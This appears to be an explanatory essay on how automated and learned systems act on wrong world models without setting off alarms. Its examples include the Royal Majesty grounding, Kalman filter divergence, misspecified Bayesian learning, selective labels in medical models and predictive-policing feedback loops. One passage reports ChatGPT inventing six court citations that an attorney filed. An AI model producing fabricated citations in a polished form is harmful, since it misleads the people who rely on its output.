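# Concealed AI failure in safety-critical systems: how a wrong model of the world goes unnoticed and how it can be found

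## What a concealed failure is

A concealed failure occurs when an automated system acts on a dangerously wrong picture of its surroundings while every signal in use looks as it would if the system were working properly. Systems that read medical images, drive vehicles or control industrial machinery all depend on an internal estimate of what is around them and what will happen next. When that estimate becomes wrong without changing a display or setting off an alarm, operators have no reason to step in, and the error can last until somebody takes a fresh measurement or damage reveals it. Engineers encountered this problem before they built such systems with machine learning. The grounding of a cruise ship in 1995, for example, involved no learned component, which makes its mechanism unusually easy to follow.

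### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The passenger ship Royal Majesty left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston at about noon on June 9, 1995. At 22:25 the next evening it ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers believed they were some 17 nautical miles further east, in the traffic lanes that lead to Boston. The accident injured none of the 1,509 people aboard, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the voyage.

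The ship's autopilot took its position from a GPS receiver, compared it with a programmed track and corrected the heading for wind and current. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable from the GPS antenna worked loose at its connector. Satellite data returned briefly at 13:09 and stopped for good about two minutes later. The investigators could not determine why the cable came loose, though it ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where anyone walking could kick it or trip over it.

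Raytheon had designed the receiver in the 1980s, before the satellite network was complete, and had given it a fallback called dead reckoning. Starting from the last known position, the receiver added up the distance and direction supplied by the ship's speed log and gyrocompass:

position(t + Δt) = position(t) + velocity(t) × Δt

The calculation did not allow for sideways drift from wind or current, and an east-north-easterly wind was pushing the ship off course. The ship drifted seventeen miles in thirty-three and a half hours, an average of about half a knot. The NTSB estimated that the wind-driven current alone could account for 0.32 knots, with wind pressure on the ship's tall superstructure adding to it.

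The receiver did give warning. It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch. It showed the small letters "SOL" and "DR" (no satellite solution; dead reckoning) on its screen, which was in the chart room behind the main console. It closed a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. It also changed a status marker in its data stream from "valid" to "invalid". STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed the autopilot to check that marker, because its designers expected a receiver without a satellite signal to send empty fields or stop sending. The main console therefore switched to dead-reckoned positions "without changing its display in any perceivable way", in the words of the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the International Chamber of Shipping.

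One further safeguard should have caught the error. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm whenever this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), an urgent letter sent two months after the accident, explains that the alarm stayed silent because both calculations now used the same compass and speed log, so they drifted together and agreed almost perfectly. If the receiver had still been supplying true satellite positions, half a knot of uncorrected drift would have crossed the 200-metre limit in under a quarter of an hour. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plots repeated its error.

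The ship also carried a working Loran-C receiver, which fixes a position from radio stations on land. The autopilot could accept data from only one receiver at a time and never compared the two. Two officers testified that they had looked at both now and then, and the chief officer recalled a difference of only about a mile at 17:00 and at 18:00. That seems inconsistent with where the ship must have been by then, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. When the master had both receivers checked after the grounding, the Loran-C gave the ship's actual position.

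Other evidence reached the bridge as well.

| Signal | What it indicated | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic log of course and speed | Courses jumping between 197° and 000° while the ship steered about 336° | Investigators interpreted it after the accident |
| Depth sounder | Far shallower water than in the traffic lanes | The alarm stood at 0 metres, its harbour setting, instead of 3; the usual setting might have given 40 minutes' warning |
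| Radar, about 18:45 | A buoy at the expected time and bearing | The chief officer took it for the lane entrance; it probably marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west |
| Lookouts, from about 20:30 | A yellow light, then high red lights, later blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing |
| Radio, about 20:42 | Fishermen calling a cruise ship at a position far outside the lanes | No one on the ship took up the warning; the call conveyed no urgency |

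The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first among the probable causes. But the officers were looking at a detailed map that showed the ship on its track, and the alarm they trusted had usually sounded before when GPS data became unreliable.

### World model, belief and divergence

A *world model* is a system's internal representation of its surroundings, which it can use to interpret them and anticipate how they may change (Zou 2026, *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*). It may consist of explicit equations or of the numerical weights a neural network acquires in training. On the Royal Majesty, it was the dead-reckoning calculation together with the stored map and track.

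A *belief* is a system's current estimate of some fact, as shown by what it acts on. The autopilot's belief about the ship's position was the pair of coordinates it steered by. The term doesn't imply consciousness. *Ground truth* is the actual state or outcome, established by a measurement that people have reason to trust more than the system's own output. Here it came from the Loran-C reading, which the master checked after the ship hit the shoal.

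Every estimate is a little wrong, so an error counts as a *divergence* only when the gap between the system's belief and the true state is large enough to make the system's actions unsafe. An error of several miles endangered nobody while the ship was in the open ocean, but it was dangerous near Nantucket Shoals. The ship reached the edge of those shoals at about 19:20, when it passed the misidentified buoy. A divergence becomes a *concealed failure* if it persists while no signal in use distinguishes the system from a healthy one.

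A *feedback channel* is any path by which information about real outcomes reaches the system or the people responsible for it. The depth sounder, the radar, the lookouts and the radio were feedback channels on this voyage. *Detection delay* is the time from the start of a divergence until someone able to act knows of it. The fishermen could see that a cruise ship was in an odd place, but that did not end the delay because they could not steer it.

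By these definitions, the detection delay was about three hours, from the edge of the shoals to the grounding, although the underlying fault was more than thirty-three hours old. For most of the voyage the error was growing but still harmless, so even a slow check would have caught it in time. A proper comparison with the Loran-C during the afternoon would have revealed the error with hours left to turn away.

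### Wrong beliefs and unreported beliefs

Two officers' actions that evening illustrate two kinds of gap that are easy to confuse. The chief officer's error was a gap between reality and what he believed. He saw a buoy on radar, mistook it for the one at the entrance to the lanes and told the master that the ship had passed it. He didn't mention that sun glare had kept him from confirming it by eye, but he seems to have believed what he reported.

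The second officer never saw the next buoy in the lanes, but when the master asked, he said he had. He later testified that the GPS showed the ship on track and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. In this case, what he reported differed from what he believed.

The Royal Majesty's receiver registered the loss of satellites and marked its data invalid, but the main console, where the officers did most of their work, did not show this. The bridge system therefore contained a fact that its main display did not report. In AI research, *latent knowledge* is information that a model represents internally but does not report. The definition does not require an intention to deceive. Information can also go unreported because the output format has no place for it.

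The two gaps call for different remedies. Reading the chief officer's mind would have revealed only a sincere belief that the ship had passed the right buoy. Only outside information can correct a wrong belief, however faithfully it is reported. There is more hope when a belief goes unreported, because the information already exists somewhere in the system.

Closing the second gap can also help with the first. The second officer was wrong about the ship's position but correctly believed that the buoy was missing. The cruise line's written procedures told officers to call the master if they failed to sight a navigation mark by the expected time. If the second officer had done so, the report of the missing buoy would have given the master grounds to doubt the map.

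### What the available signals could have revealed

The Royal Majesty had the means to discover its error, but other systems may not. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) offers a formal way to distinguish these situations. For a failing system in state s and a set M of measurements in use, δ(s, M) equals 1 if at least one of those measurements falls outside the range it shows when the system is healthy, and 0 otherwise. A is the set of all measurements that anyone could construct from the signals the system makes available.

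- If δ(s, M) = 0 but δ(s, A) = 1, the blindness is *incidental*. The evidence exists and nobody has set up the monitor that would use it.
- If δ(s, A) = 0, the blindness is *structural*. No analysis of the available signals, however clever, can separate the failing system from a healthy one.

As long as M stays fixed, the expected time to detection is infinite in either case. The failure is detected only when someone adds a measurement or audits the outputs directly, or when the harm becomes visible in some other way.

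The grounding belongs in the incidental class because comparing independent sensors would have exposed the error. It would have been structural if the autopilot had been alone on the ship with only a compass heading and a forward speed. Those two readings can be the same whether or not a current is carrying the ship sideways, so even better software could not have detected the drift without another instrument.

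Whether a failure is structurally undetectable depends on which signals count as available. Bajaj applies the term "structural" to a programming error in an open-source library for training language models. The usual training curves looked normal, and a contributor found the error by comparing the code with a published specification. That specification already existed, but it was not among the signals that the training process produced. "Structurally undetectable" therefore always means undetectable from a stated set of signals, and the reliability of such a claim depends on how well that set is chosen.

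Bajaj also tried to measure how common silent failures are. Of 36 publicly documented incidents, she classed 19, or 53%, as silent, meaning that no alert fired and people learned of the problem from an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The sample is small and non-random, and Bajaj, an independent researcher, labelled the incidents herself. A second annotator checked 20 of them, but only for the type of failure, not for whether it was silent. The sample also includes systems that are not safety-critical AI, such as the Post Office Horizon accounting system in Britain. Five of the 19 silent cases are failures of the evaluation machinery, a class that the paper treats as silent by definition; without that class the count is 14 of 31, or 45%. More fundamentally, such a collection can include only incidents that someone has discovered. The figures support the claim that silent failures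 occur in many kinds of system, but not an estimate of their rate.

### What learned systems add

After the grounding, investigators could trace the fault to a documented difference in how two manufacturers interpreted a data standard. The NTSB concluded that a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out what would happen if each component failed, would probably have exposed the weakness beforehand. This analysis requires a description of what each component is supposed to do.

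A learned component is specified by a set of training examples instead of a written functional specification, according to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so the specification is always incomplete, and safety depends on the assumption that the component behaves sensibly on inputs that fall between its training examples. The report mentions an image classifier, meant to tell bears from dogs, that relied on snow in the background as evidence for bears. No engineer wrote that rule, so it did not appear in any design document.

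Detectors meant to raise an alarm when a system meets something unfamiliar are imperfect. The National Academies explain that a network learns to represent only the features its training task required, so a detector can miss a new kind of object that differs from familiar ones only in other features. Developers assume that the training data covered all the variation that matters, but they cannot check this before deployment. Zou adds that learned models often leave out operating assumptions and safety limits. A model can therefore predict well under familiar conditions without representing the conditions on which its safety depends.

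Learned systems can also produce wrong output in the same polished form as correct output. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an example Bajaj uses, a New York attorney filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The citations looked real, and he did not recognize them as false when he reviewed them. The Royal Majesty's receiver had a milder version of this fault. It displayed dead-reckoned coordinates in the same size and format as satellite positions, but it also set an "invalid" marker that a better autopilot could have used. The invented citations had no such marker, and only a search of the legal record could have exposed them.

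A loose antenna cable affects one ship, but a trained model may run with identical weights in thousands of vehicles or in many hospitals, and every copy that receives the same input makes the same mistake. Agreement between copies is then no more informative than the agreement between the Royal Majesty's two dead-reckoned positions. Ordinary software has the same weakness. The NTSB sent its urgent warning to the whole shipping industry because other vessels carried similar bridge systems, but it could name the faulty interface and the condition that triggered the failure. With a learned model, the operators of the other copies may not know which inputs to look for.

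## How a wrong model keeps agreeing with the data it receives

A wrong world model can persist even though most control systems compare a prediction with a sensor reading many times a second. The comparison failed on the Royal Majesty, where both positions came from the same instruments. A wrong model can also persist when the readings are sound, partly because of how an estimator weighs new evidence against what it has already accumulated.

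### A filter that becomes too sure

The Kalman filter is a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements, and engineers use it in navigation, tracking and control. In one dimension it stores an estimate x̂ and a variance P, which is the square of the standard deviation it claims for that estimate. If the designer expects the quantity to stay roughly constant, each step runs as follows:

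1. **Prediction.** The estimate carries over unchanged. Its variance grows to P⁻ = P + Q, where Q is the variance of the random change the designer expects in one step.
2. **Residual.** The filter subtracts the prediction from the new reading y, giving r = y − x̂.
3. **Gain.** The filter computes K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R), where R is the variance of the sensor's noise. K lies between 0 and 1.
4. **Update.** The new estimate is x̂ + K·r, and the new variance is (1 − K)·P⁻.

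A small P means high calculated accuracy and produces a small gain, so new readings change the filter's estimate very little. P is calculated from Q and R, which the designer chose, and not from the readings y, so even a very surprising reading cannot reduce the calculated accuracy. Teunissen and colleagues show this with a pair of satellite receivers. Their filter assumed that a timing bias between the two varied by 0.2 nanoseconds per square root of a second, when the correct figure was 0.5. It reported the error variances implied by the wrong figure rather than the actual ones.

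Suppose an engineer sets Q to 0, believing that a quantity is constant, when it actually starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 at every step. The sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the filter begins with no firm estimate, its gain at step t is 1/t, so its estimate is the plain average of all the readings so far. That average is about half the quantity's latest value, so the estimate falls further and further behind.

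| Step | True value | Estimate, on average | Error | Claimed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.03 |

The error exceeds the claimed standard deviation after about 34 steps, and by step 1,000 it is more than 150 times as large. At that point the readings are still accurate and lie about 5 above the estimate. But with a gain of 1/1,000, a residual of 5 moves the estimate by only 0.005, while the true value moves by 0.01.

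Control engineers call this filter divergence. Fitzgerald (1971), in *Divergence of the Kalman filter*, showed that the mean-square error can grow without bound, and that raising the assumed process noise Q may or may not correct it. Similarly, in the example, if the engineer allows for random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01 a step, the same size as the drift, the error stops growing but settles near 1, ten times the filter's reported standard deviation of 0.1. This allowance is too small because random changes partly cancel out, while the drift keeps adding up. Allowing for 0.1 a step reduces the error to about 0.1 and raises the reported standard deviation to 0.3, which is large enough to include the error. However, the estimate then follows more of the sensor's noise.

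A nonlinear sensor, whose output is not proportional to the quantity it measures, can also cause overconfidence. The extended, unscented and other variants of the Kalman filter share one framework for handling such sensors. *A new framework for nonlinear Kalman filters* (2024) finds that the shared framework tends to give overconfident and less accurate estimates.

### The residual test

The residuals in the example contain plain evidence of the error. If the model is right, each residual should come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance S = P⁻ + R. The normalised squared residual is

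q = r² / S

and under a correct model it follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Its average is then 1, and it exceeds 6.6 only once in a hundred readings. At step 1,000 of the example its average is about 26, and nearly every reading exceeds the limit.

Adding up q over several readings makes the test more sensitive. The sum over 20 readings follows a chi-squared distribution with 20 degrees of freedom, which exceeds 37.6 one time in a hundred. In the example, the sum reaches 37.6 at about step 200 on average, when the estimate is wrong by 1. The test measures the error relative to the sensor's noise, so a noisier sensor delays detection. With ten times as much noise and the same drift, the sum would reach 37.6 only after about 1,900 steps, when the error would be more than 9.

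This statistic is usually called *normalised innovation squared*, and engineers often use it to look for errors in a tracking model, according to *Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications* (2024). The same work calls accurate model assessment an open challenge. Assessment is difficult partly because a large residual does not identify its cause. In their lecture slides *Kalman Filter Properties*, Gustafsson and Hendeby list the possible causes as errors in the model, errors in the description of the sensor, faulty or missing readings, and numerical problems. The first two require a new design, while a restart can deal with the others.

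Engineers also use the test to reject outliers. If a residual is improbably large, the software treats the reading as faulty and discards it. This guards against bad sensors, but when the model is wrong, it can discard the valid readings that would expose the error. The web guide *Failure Modes* notes that too strict a threshold can discard valid measurements. Suppose the filter in the example rejects any residual beyond three standard deviations. By step 1,000 it rejects more than 97% of readings, all of them valid, and keeps only the few that noise brings close to the wrong estimate. Anyone who monitors only the accepted readings will find no residual beyond the threshold. The rejection rate would reveal the problem, because a correct model rejects only about 0.3% of readings.

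### Readings that cannot refute the belief

The residual test works only if the readings carry information about the true value. Suppose the sensor in the example fails after its first reading and the software substitutes the filter's own latest estimate. Every residual is then exactly 0, so the estimate never changes, and a test that checks only for large residuals does not detect the failure. At step 1,000 the estimate is wrong by about 10, twice the error with the working sensor, but the filter's calculated standard deviation is 0.03 in both cases.

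A lower limit on the sum would help here. A healthy filter's sum over 20 readings falls below 8.3 only one time in a hundred, so a sum of 0 is suspicious. The position alarm on the Royal Majesty had only an upper limit. But a lower limit also fails if the substituted value picks up fresh noise of the usual size before it reaches the filter. The residuals then have the same distribution as they would under a correct model, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

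The missing property is called *observability* in control theory. A system is observable if its outputs over time are enough to determine its internal state. For example, a sensor might report y = x + b, where x is the quantity of interest and b is an unknown constant offset. It reads 10 whether the true value is 10 with no offset or 0 with an offset of 10, so no function of the readings can distinguish the two cases. With random noise, if two states produce the same distribution of readings, any alarm based on those readings sounds equally often in both, so its detection rate can't be higher than its false-alarm rate. This inability to distinguish states from the readings is what makes a failure structural in Bajaj's sense.

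For a linear system, engineers can calculate whether the state is observable. A matrix H describes how the state produces readings, and a matrix F describes how the state changes in one step. Engineers stack the rows of H, HF, HF² and so on, and the state is observable if the stack has as many independent rows as there are unknowns. In the offset example every row is [1 1], so the stack has only one independent row for two unknowns. A second sensor without an offset adds the row [1 0], which makes the state observable.

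However, the calculation covers only the unknowns that the engineer wrote down. If the engineer forgot the offset, the model has one unknown and one sensor, so it passes. The residual test has the same gap. In the drifting example, a quantity that rises by 0.01 a step and a sensor whose offset rises by 0.01 a step give identical residuals. The test can show that something has changed, but another measurement is needed to tell whether it was the quantity or the offset.

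A different action can sometimes substitute for a second sensor. Suppose an instrument's reading is a scale factor times a known setting, plus an offset. At a setting of 5, a factor of 1 with no offset and a factor of 0.8 with an offset of 1 both give a reading of 5, so an operator who never changes the setting can't tell which is right. Changing the setting to 10 would show which is right, because the first combination would give a reading of 10 and the second a reading of 9.

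### Learning when every hypothesis is wrong

A filter with a fixed model can only adjust its estimate, while a learning system can also choose between hypotheses about how the world works. Bayesian learning gives each hypothesis a starting probability and revises it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the data. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, examined what happens when the hypotheses may not include the process that generated the data.

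Under certain conditions the learner's belief ends up confined to the hypotheses that fit best. The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistical term that has nothing to do with an unsafe gap between belief and truth. If q(y) is the true probability of an observation y and q_θ(y) is the probability under hypothesis θ, it is

KL(θ) = Σ q(y) · ln [ q(y) / q_θ(y) ]

with the sum running over all possible observations. It is 0 when the hypothesis is exactly right and grows as the fit gets worse. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, show that the probability of any group of clearly worse hypotheses shrinks exponentially as data accumulate.

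They illustrate the theorem with a fair coin and a learner who considers only four probabilities of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The belief settles on 0.6. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the learner favours 0.6 over 0.3 by about 800 to 1 if both started equal, and more data make the learner more certain of this false value. If the only options are 0.25 and 0.75, they fit equally well and the belief never settles. Each surplus head multiplies the odds on 0.75 by three, so five more heads than tails gives odds of 243 to 1, and a later run of tails will reverse them.

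The theorem assumes independent observations from a fixed source that the learner's actions do not influence. The drifting quantity violates that assumption, but the filter makes the same mistake. All its hypotheses treat the quantity as constant, and it assigns ever more probability to values near the constant that best fits the data so far. More flexible models can also have this problem. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters.

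Bayesian updating only compares hypotheses with one another, so the most probable hypothesis can still fit the data badly. The learner could check that fit at any time, but the check is a separate step that Bayes' rule does not include. For example, if the most probable hypothesis is that a coin has a 0.6 probability of heads, the learner should expect about 600 heads in 1,000 flips, with a standard deviation of about 15. A count near 500 would rule that hypothesis out.

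### Actions that leave an error untested

When a system acts on its beliefs, those beliefs help determine which data it sees. Economists have studied the stable errors that result. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) analyses games in which each player responds as well as possible to what he believes about the others. In a self-confirming equilibrium, no player sees anything that contradicts his beliefs, because they are correct about everything that happens during play, but they may be wrong about what would happen if someone played differently.

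A firm may stay out of a market, for instance, because it expects the established seller to start a price war. As long as it stays out, it never sees what the seller would do. The firm may have an adequate model that allows for a peaceful response, and lack only the data it would get by entering. Outside knowledge can sometimes substitute for that data. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) narrowed the set of equilibria by letting players reason from information about payoffs. If the firm knows that a price war would ruin the seller, it has reason to doubt that the seller would start one, even without entering the market.

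In 1974, the economist Michael Rothschild helped to found a line of work on the same problem for a single learner. It studies bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options of unknown value and sees only the result of the one it chose. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) summarizes the finding that, when experiments are costly, a learner may behave optimally and still end up with wrong beliefs.

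For example, a learner may be choosing between an established treatment that works 45% of the time and a new one that works 60% of the time. The learner starts out regarding every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for the new treatment, so it expects a rate of 50% and tries it. If the first trial fails, the expected rate drops to 33%, which is below 45%, and a learner who cares only about the next result will never try the new treatment again. That happens to 40% of such learners after a single trial. A more patient learner would continue for longer, but a long enough run of bad luck would still make further trials seem not worthwhile.

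The learner can correct this error by continuing to explore. If it keeps using the new treatment in a small fixed share of cases, its estimate will approach 60%. This assumes that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, and that somebody will accept the risk of choosing an action that currently looks worse. That risk may be hard to accept in a hospital or a chemical plant.

### When exploration is not enough

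Esponda and Pouzo combined Berk's theorem with learning from one's own actions. Their Berk–Nash equilibrium, in the version for one learner, consists of a pattern of actions and a belief that meet two conditions:

- Every action the learner uses is the best available according to the belief.
- The belief gives weight only to the hypotheses that best fit the data which this pattern of actions produces. The misfit under each action counts in proportion to how often the learner takes that action.

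An example about overconfidence shows how well such a belief can agree with the data. A person's output is (ability + effort) × return, plus random noise. Her true ability and the true return are both 1, but she is certain that her ability is 2 and wants to learn the return. She tries to maximize her expected output minus half the square of her effort, so she sets effort equal to what she believes the return is. The ideal effort is 1, because the true return is 1.

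If she works at effort 1 for some time, her average output is (1 + 1) × 1 = 2. She believes that ability plus effort comes to 3, so she concludes that the return is only 0.67 and reduces her effort to match. Average output falls to 1.67, which she interprets as a return of 0.63. Her effort and her believed return both converge to 0.618. There she predicts an output of 2.618 × 0.618 = 1.618, which equals the true average of 1.618 × 1. Her residuals average zero, so the test described above would detect no error, even though her believed return and her effort are both 38% too low.

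If she went back to an effort of 1, she would predict 1.85 but get 2 on average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, however, it would take nearly 200 trials for that gap to reach twice its standard error. Even after noticing the gap, she would just revise the return again unless she were willing to doubt her ability. If she were willing, results at two effort levels would be enough to work out both her ability and the return.

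Another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples shows the limits of exploration more clearly. A monopolist chooses between a price of 2, at which average sales are 34, and a price of 10, at which they are 2. He assumes that sales fall along a straight line as the price rises. A straight line can fit two prices, but the range of lines he considers excludes the right one. When he charges 2 for a long time, the best-fitting line predicts that 10 would earn more, and when he charges 10 for a long time, it predicts that 2 would. The only equilibrium is therefore a mixture in which he charges 10 in one period out of 36 and believes that both prices earn about 67, when a price of 2 actually earns 68 and a price of 10 earns 20.

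The monopolist never stops experimenting but never learns the truth. Each time he charges 10, he expects to sell between six and seven units and sells about two, even though random variation has a standard deviation of only 1. A residual test on those periods would expose the faulty model almost immediately. The theory assumes that he never runs one, because he takes the set of lines for granted and only asks which of them fits best. Exploration gave him data that contradicted his model, but to make use of them he would also need to check whether the best line fits the data well.

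Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but it may not converge. Their basic model assumes a stable environment in which the same decision recurs. Their 2026 survey adds that if an action is the single best choice under every belief that best fits the action's own results, a learner who starts close to such a belief will, with high probability, settle on that action for good, even if that belief is wrong. The survey also finds that planning ahead doesn't necessarily help. At an equilibrium where the best-fitting hypotheses agree about the results of the actions in use, a forward-looking learner expects to learn nothing from those results and chooses the same actions as a short-sighted one.

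### Data that nobody thinks to examine

An error can also persist when the data that would refute it have already been recorded. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) isolates this possibility by assuming that people can see the outcomes of all their options, including those they did not choose. People in the model ignore data only if their view of the world implies that the data are useless for any decision, but a wrong view may imply this about the data that show it is wrong.

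Their leading example is a patient who takes a cold medicine that has no effect. Suppose half of all colds clear up quickly with or without it, but the patient is certain only a quarter do so without it. To learn how well the medicine works, she tracks her recovery when she takes it and correctly arrives at one half. She sees no reason to track her other colds because she thinks she already knows how often they clear up quickly. She concludes that the medicine doubles her chance of a quick recovery, and everything she has noticed is consistent with that.

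An error is *attentionally stable* if the data a person notices do not become infinitely less likely under her model than under the true one as time goes on. Someone who paid attention to everything would abandon a wrong model unless it included a hypothesis that predicts the same observations as the truth. That exception is a failure of observability. When attention is limited, a wrong model can go unnoticed in many other ways.

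An error lasts much longer when the person is certain. If the patient had been unsure whether the rate without medicine was one in eight or one in four, she might have had reason to keep count, and would have found that it was one in two. Some errors can last whatever the person's goal, such as being completely certain of a false value, ignoring an outcome that can occur, or neglecting a signal that predicts something. A model with too many possible outcomes or predictors is easier to detect, because the person looks for things that don't appear.

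A hypothetical bagel seller, based on a study by the economist Steven Levitt, will notice if she misjudges demand at the price she charges, because her profits will differ from what she expected. If she misjudges demand only at other prices, her profits will match her expectations indefinitely. Levitt found from the real seller's own records that the seller set reasonable quantities but poor prices.

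Whether anyone discovers the error therefore depends less on the size of the loss than on whether routine decisions require someone to look at the relevant data. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues point out that someone who delegates decisions to other people or to algorithms gets answers to the questions she thought of, but loses the chance to stumble on evidence that they were the wrong questions. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Esponda and co-workers, in which participants made repeated predictions and could see a full history of outcomes. Participants who were told some of the underlying probabilities in advance made less use of the history to correct their mistakes than those who had to learn the probabilities from it.

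The paper acknowledges that its model exaggerates how much people can ignore, since they notice a dramatic enough event even when they aren't looking for it. A slow statistical discrepancy doesn't attract attention in this way, so someone has to decide to calculate it. The calculation also requires recorded outcomes, but in many deployed systems, the system's decision prevents the outcome from ever being observed.

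## How a system's decisions remove the evidence against it

When a hospital's model rates a patient as low-risk, doctors may decide not to test her. If she has the disease, the records contain no trace of the mistake. Machine-learning researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the outcome, or label, is available only where an earlier decision allowed people to see it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies it with data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. Bail is a standard example, because a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him.

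### Selective labels

Let X be the information the model receives, Y the true outcome (1 for disease) and S the decision to test (1 for yes). The records contain Y only where S = 1, so the hospital can use them to estimate P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1), but it needs P(Y = 1 | X). The two are equal only if, among patients with the same X, the decision to test is unrelated to whether they have the disease.

Suppose 10,000 patients arrive with chest pain. The model flags 1,000 of them, and doctors test only those 1,000 and find disease in 300. Of the other 9,000, 180 also have the disease. The only recorded cases are ones the model flagged, so its recorded sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it catches, is 100%. The real figure is 300 out of 480, or 62.5%. If the model deteriorated and missed 360 patients instead of 180, with the same results among those it flagged, the records would be the same.

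Without further assumptions, the records show only that between 3% and 93% of the patients have the disease, because any number of the 9,000 untested patients might have it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates by assuming that selection depended only on recorded information and that every kind of case had some chance of being selected. Where decision-makers also used information that the algorithm lacks, the paper obtains only ranges. The assumption that every kind of case had some chance of being selected is rarely reasonable, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), because the cases that experts find easy to screen out never enter the labelled data.

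The doctors' extra information can also reverse a model's ranking. Some heart disease shows clearly on an electrocardiogram (ECG), but other forms can occur with a normal one. A patient who has an invasive test despite a normal ECG probably had worrying symptoms or blood results. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be a sign of the forms of disease that an ECG can miss.

Suppose 5% of patients have this invisible disease, regardless of their ECG. Among patients with a normal ECG, doctors test 80% of those who have it and 10% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, the odds of invisible disease are then eight times higher among the tested patients than among all patients with a normal ECG. Its probability rises from 5% to about 30% among the tested and falls to about 1% among the untested. If doctors test 90% of patients with an abnormal ECG, whether or not they have the invisible disease,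 its probability among those tested stays at 5%. Visible disease adds, say, 5 percentage points of risk for patients with a normal ECG and 25 for those with an abnormal one.

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk among tested patients | about 35% | about 30% |
| Total risk among untested patients | about 6% | about 30% |

A model that fits the tested patients perfectly will rank the untested ones in the wrong order.

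In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) describe this mechanism and report a pattern consistent with it in real patients. They trained three ECG models on emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, to predict whether doctors would then insert a stent or perform a bypass. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome receives a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The models' AUCs were 0.74 to 0.77 among catheterised patients, but 0.38 to 0.48 among untested patients, for whom the outcome was a major cardiac event within 30 days.

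The two groups were scored on different outcomes, and a cardiac event can occur for reasons other than a missed diagnosis, so the drop does not directly measure missed heart disease. Another comparison makes selection a more convincing explanation. Schubert and colleagues trained other models on patients in Chongqing, China, and applied them to the same untested group. A model for blocked arteries, which tend to show on an ECG, scored 0.71, while a model for unstable angina, which may not, scored 0.31. In a simulation, reweighting the tested patients according to the model's own inputs did not prevent the reversal. Reweighting them by their true probability of being tested prevented it, but this used information the model lacked.

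### Runaway feedback

Decisions can also distort the records by determining how often anyone looks in a given place. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed software that sends police to areas according to past crime records. Their simplest model has one officer, two areas and an urn containing red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day runs as follows:

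1. Someone draws a ball, and its colour decides where the officer goes.
2. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in area A or λ_B in area B.
3. The ball goes back into the urn. If the officer found a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in with it.

The share of red balls represents both the system's estimate of A's share of the crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of red balls in the urn settles at a random value. That value follows a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one area ends up with more than nine-tenths of the patrols. Starting with ten of each makes a near-even split more likely, but the final share is still random, so the patrols can stay uneven even though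 the crime rates are equal.

If the rates differ at all, the area with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a 10% rate in A and an 11% rate in B. The odds that a new ball is black, the color for B, are then always 1.1 times the odds of drawing black from the urn, so the black share keeps rising toward 100%. A correct split would give B about 52% of patrols.

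That result concerns the very long run. Starting from equal numbers and ignoring chance, the number of red balls would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before B reached 90%. With rates this close, chance in the first few discoveries matters far more in practice. The takeover is much faster if old records expire, because new discoveries then make up a larger part of the total. Ensign and colleagues let records expire in their simulation of two Oakland districts, which used estimated rates of drug use. Within 1,000 simulated days, the system was sending essentially all patrols to one district, although the estimated rates justified sending only 56.7% there.

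Residents' reports reduce the error because they don't depend on where the officer went. If reports and discoveries count equally and both reflect the true rates, the urn's equation gives that district about 60%, which is much closer but still too high.

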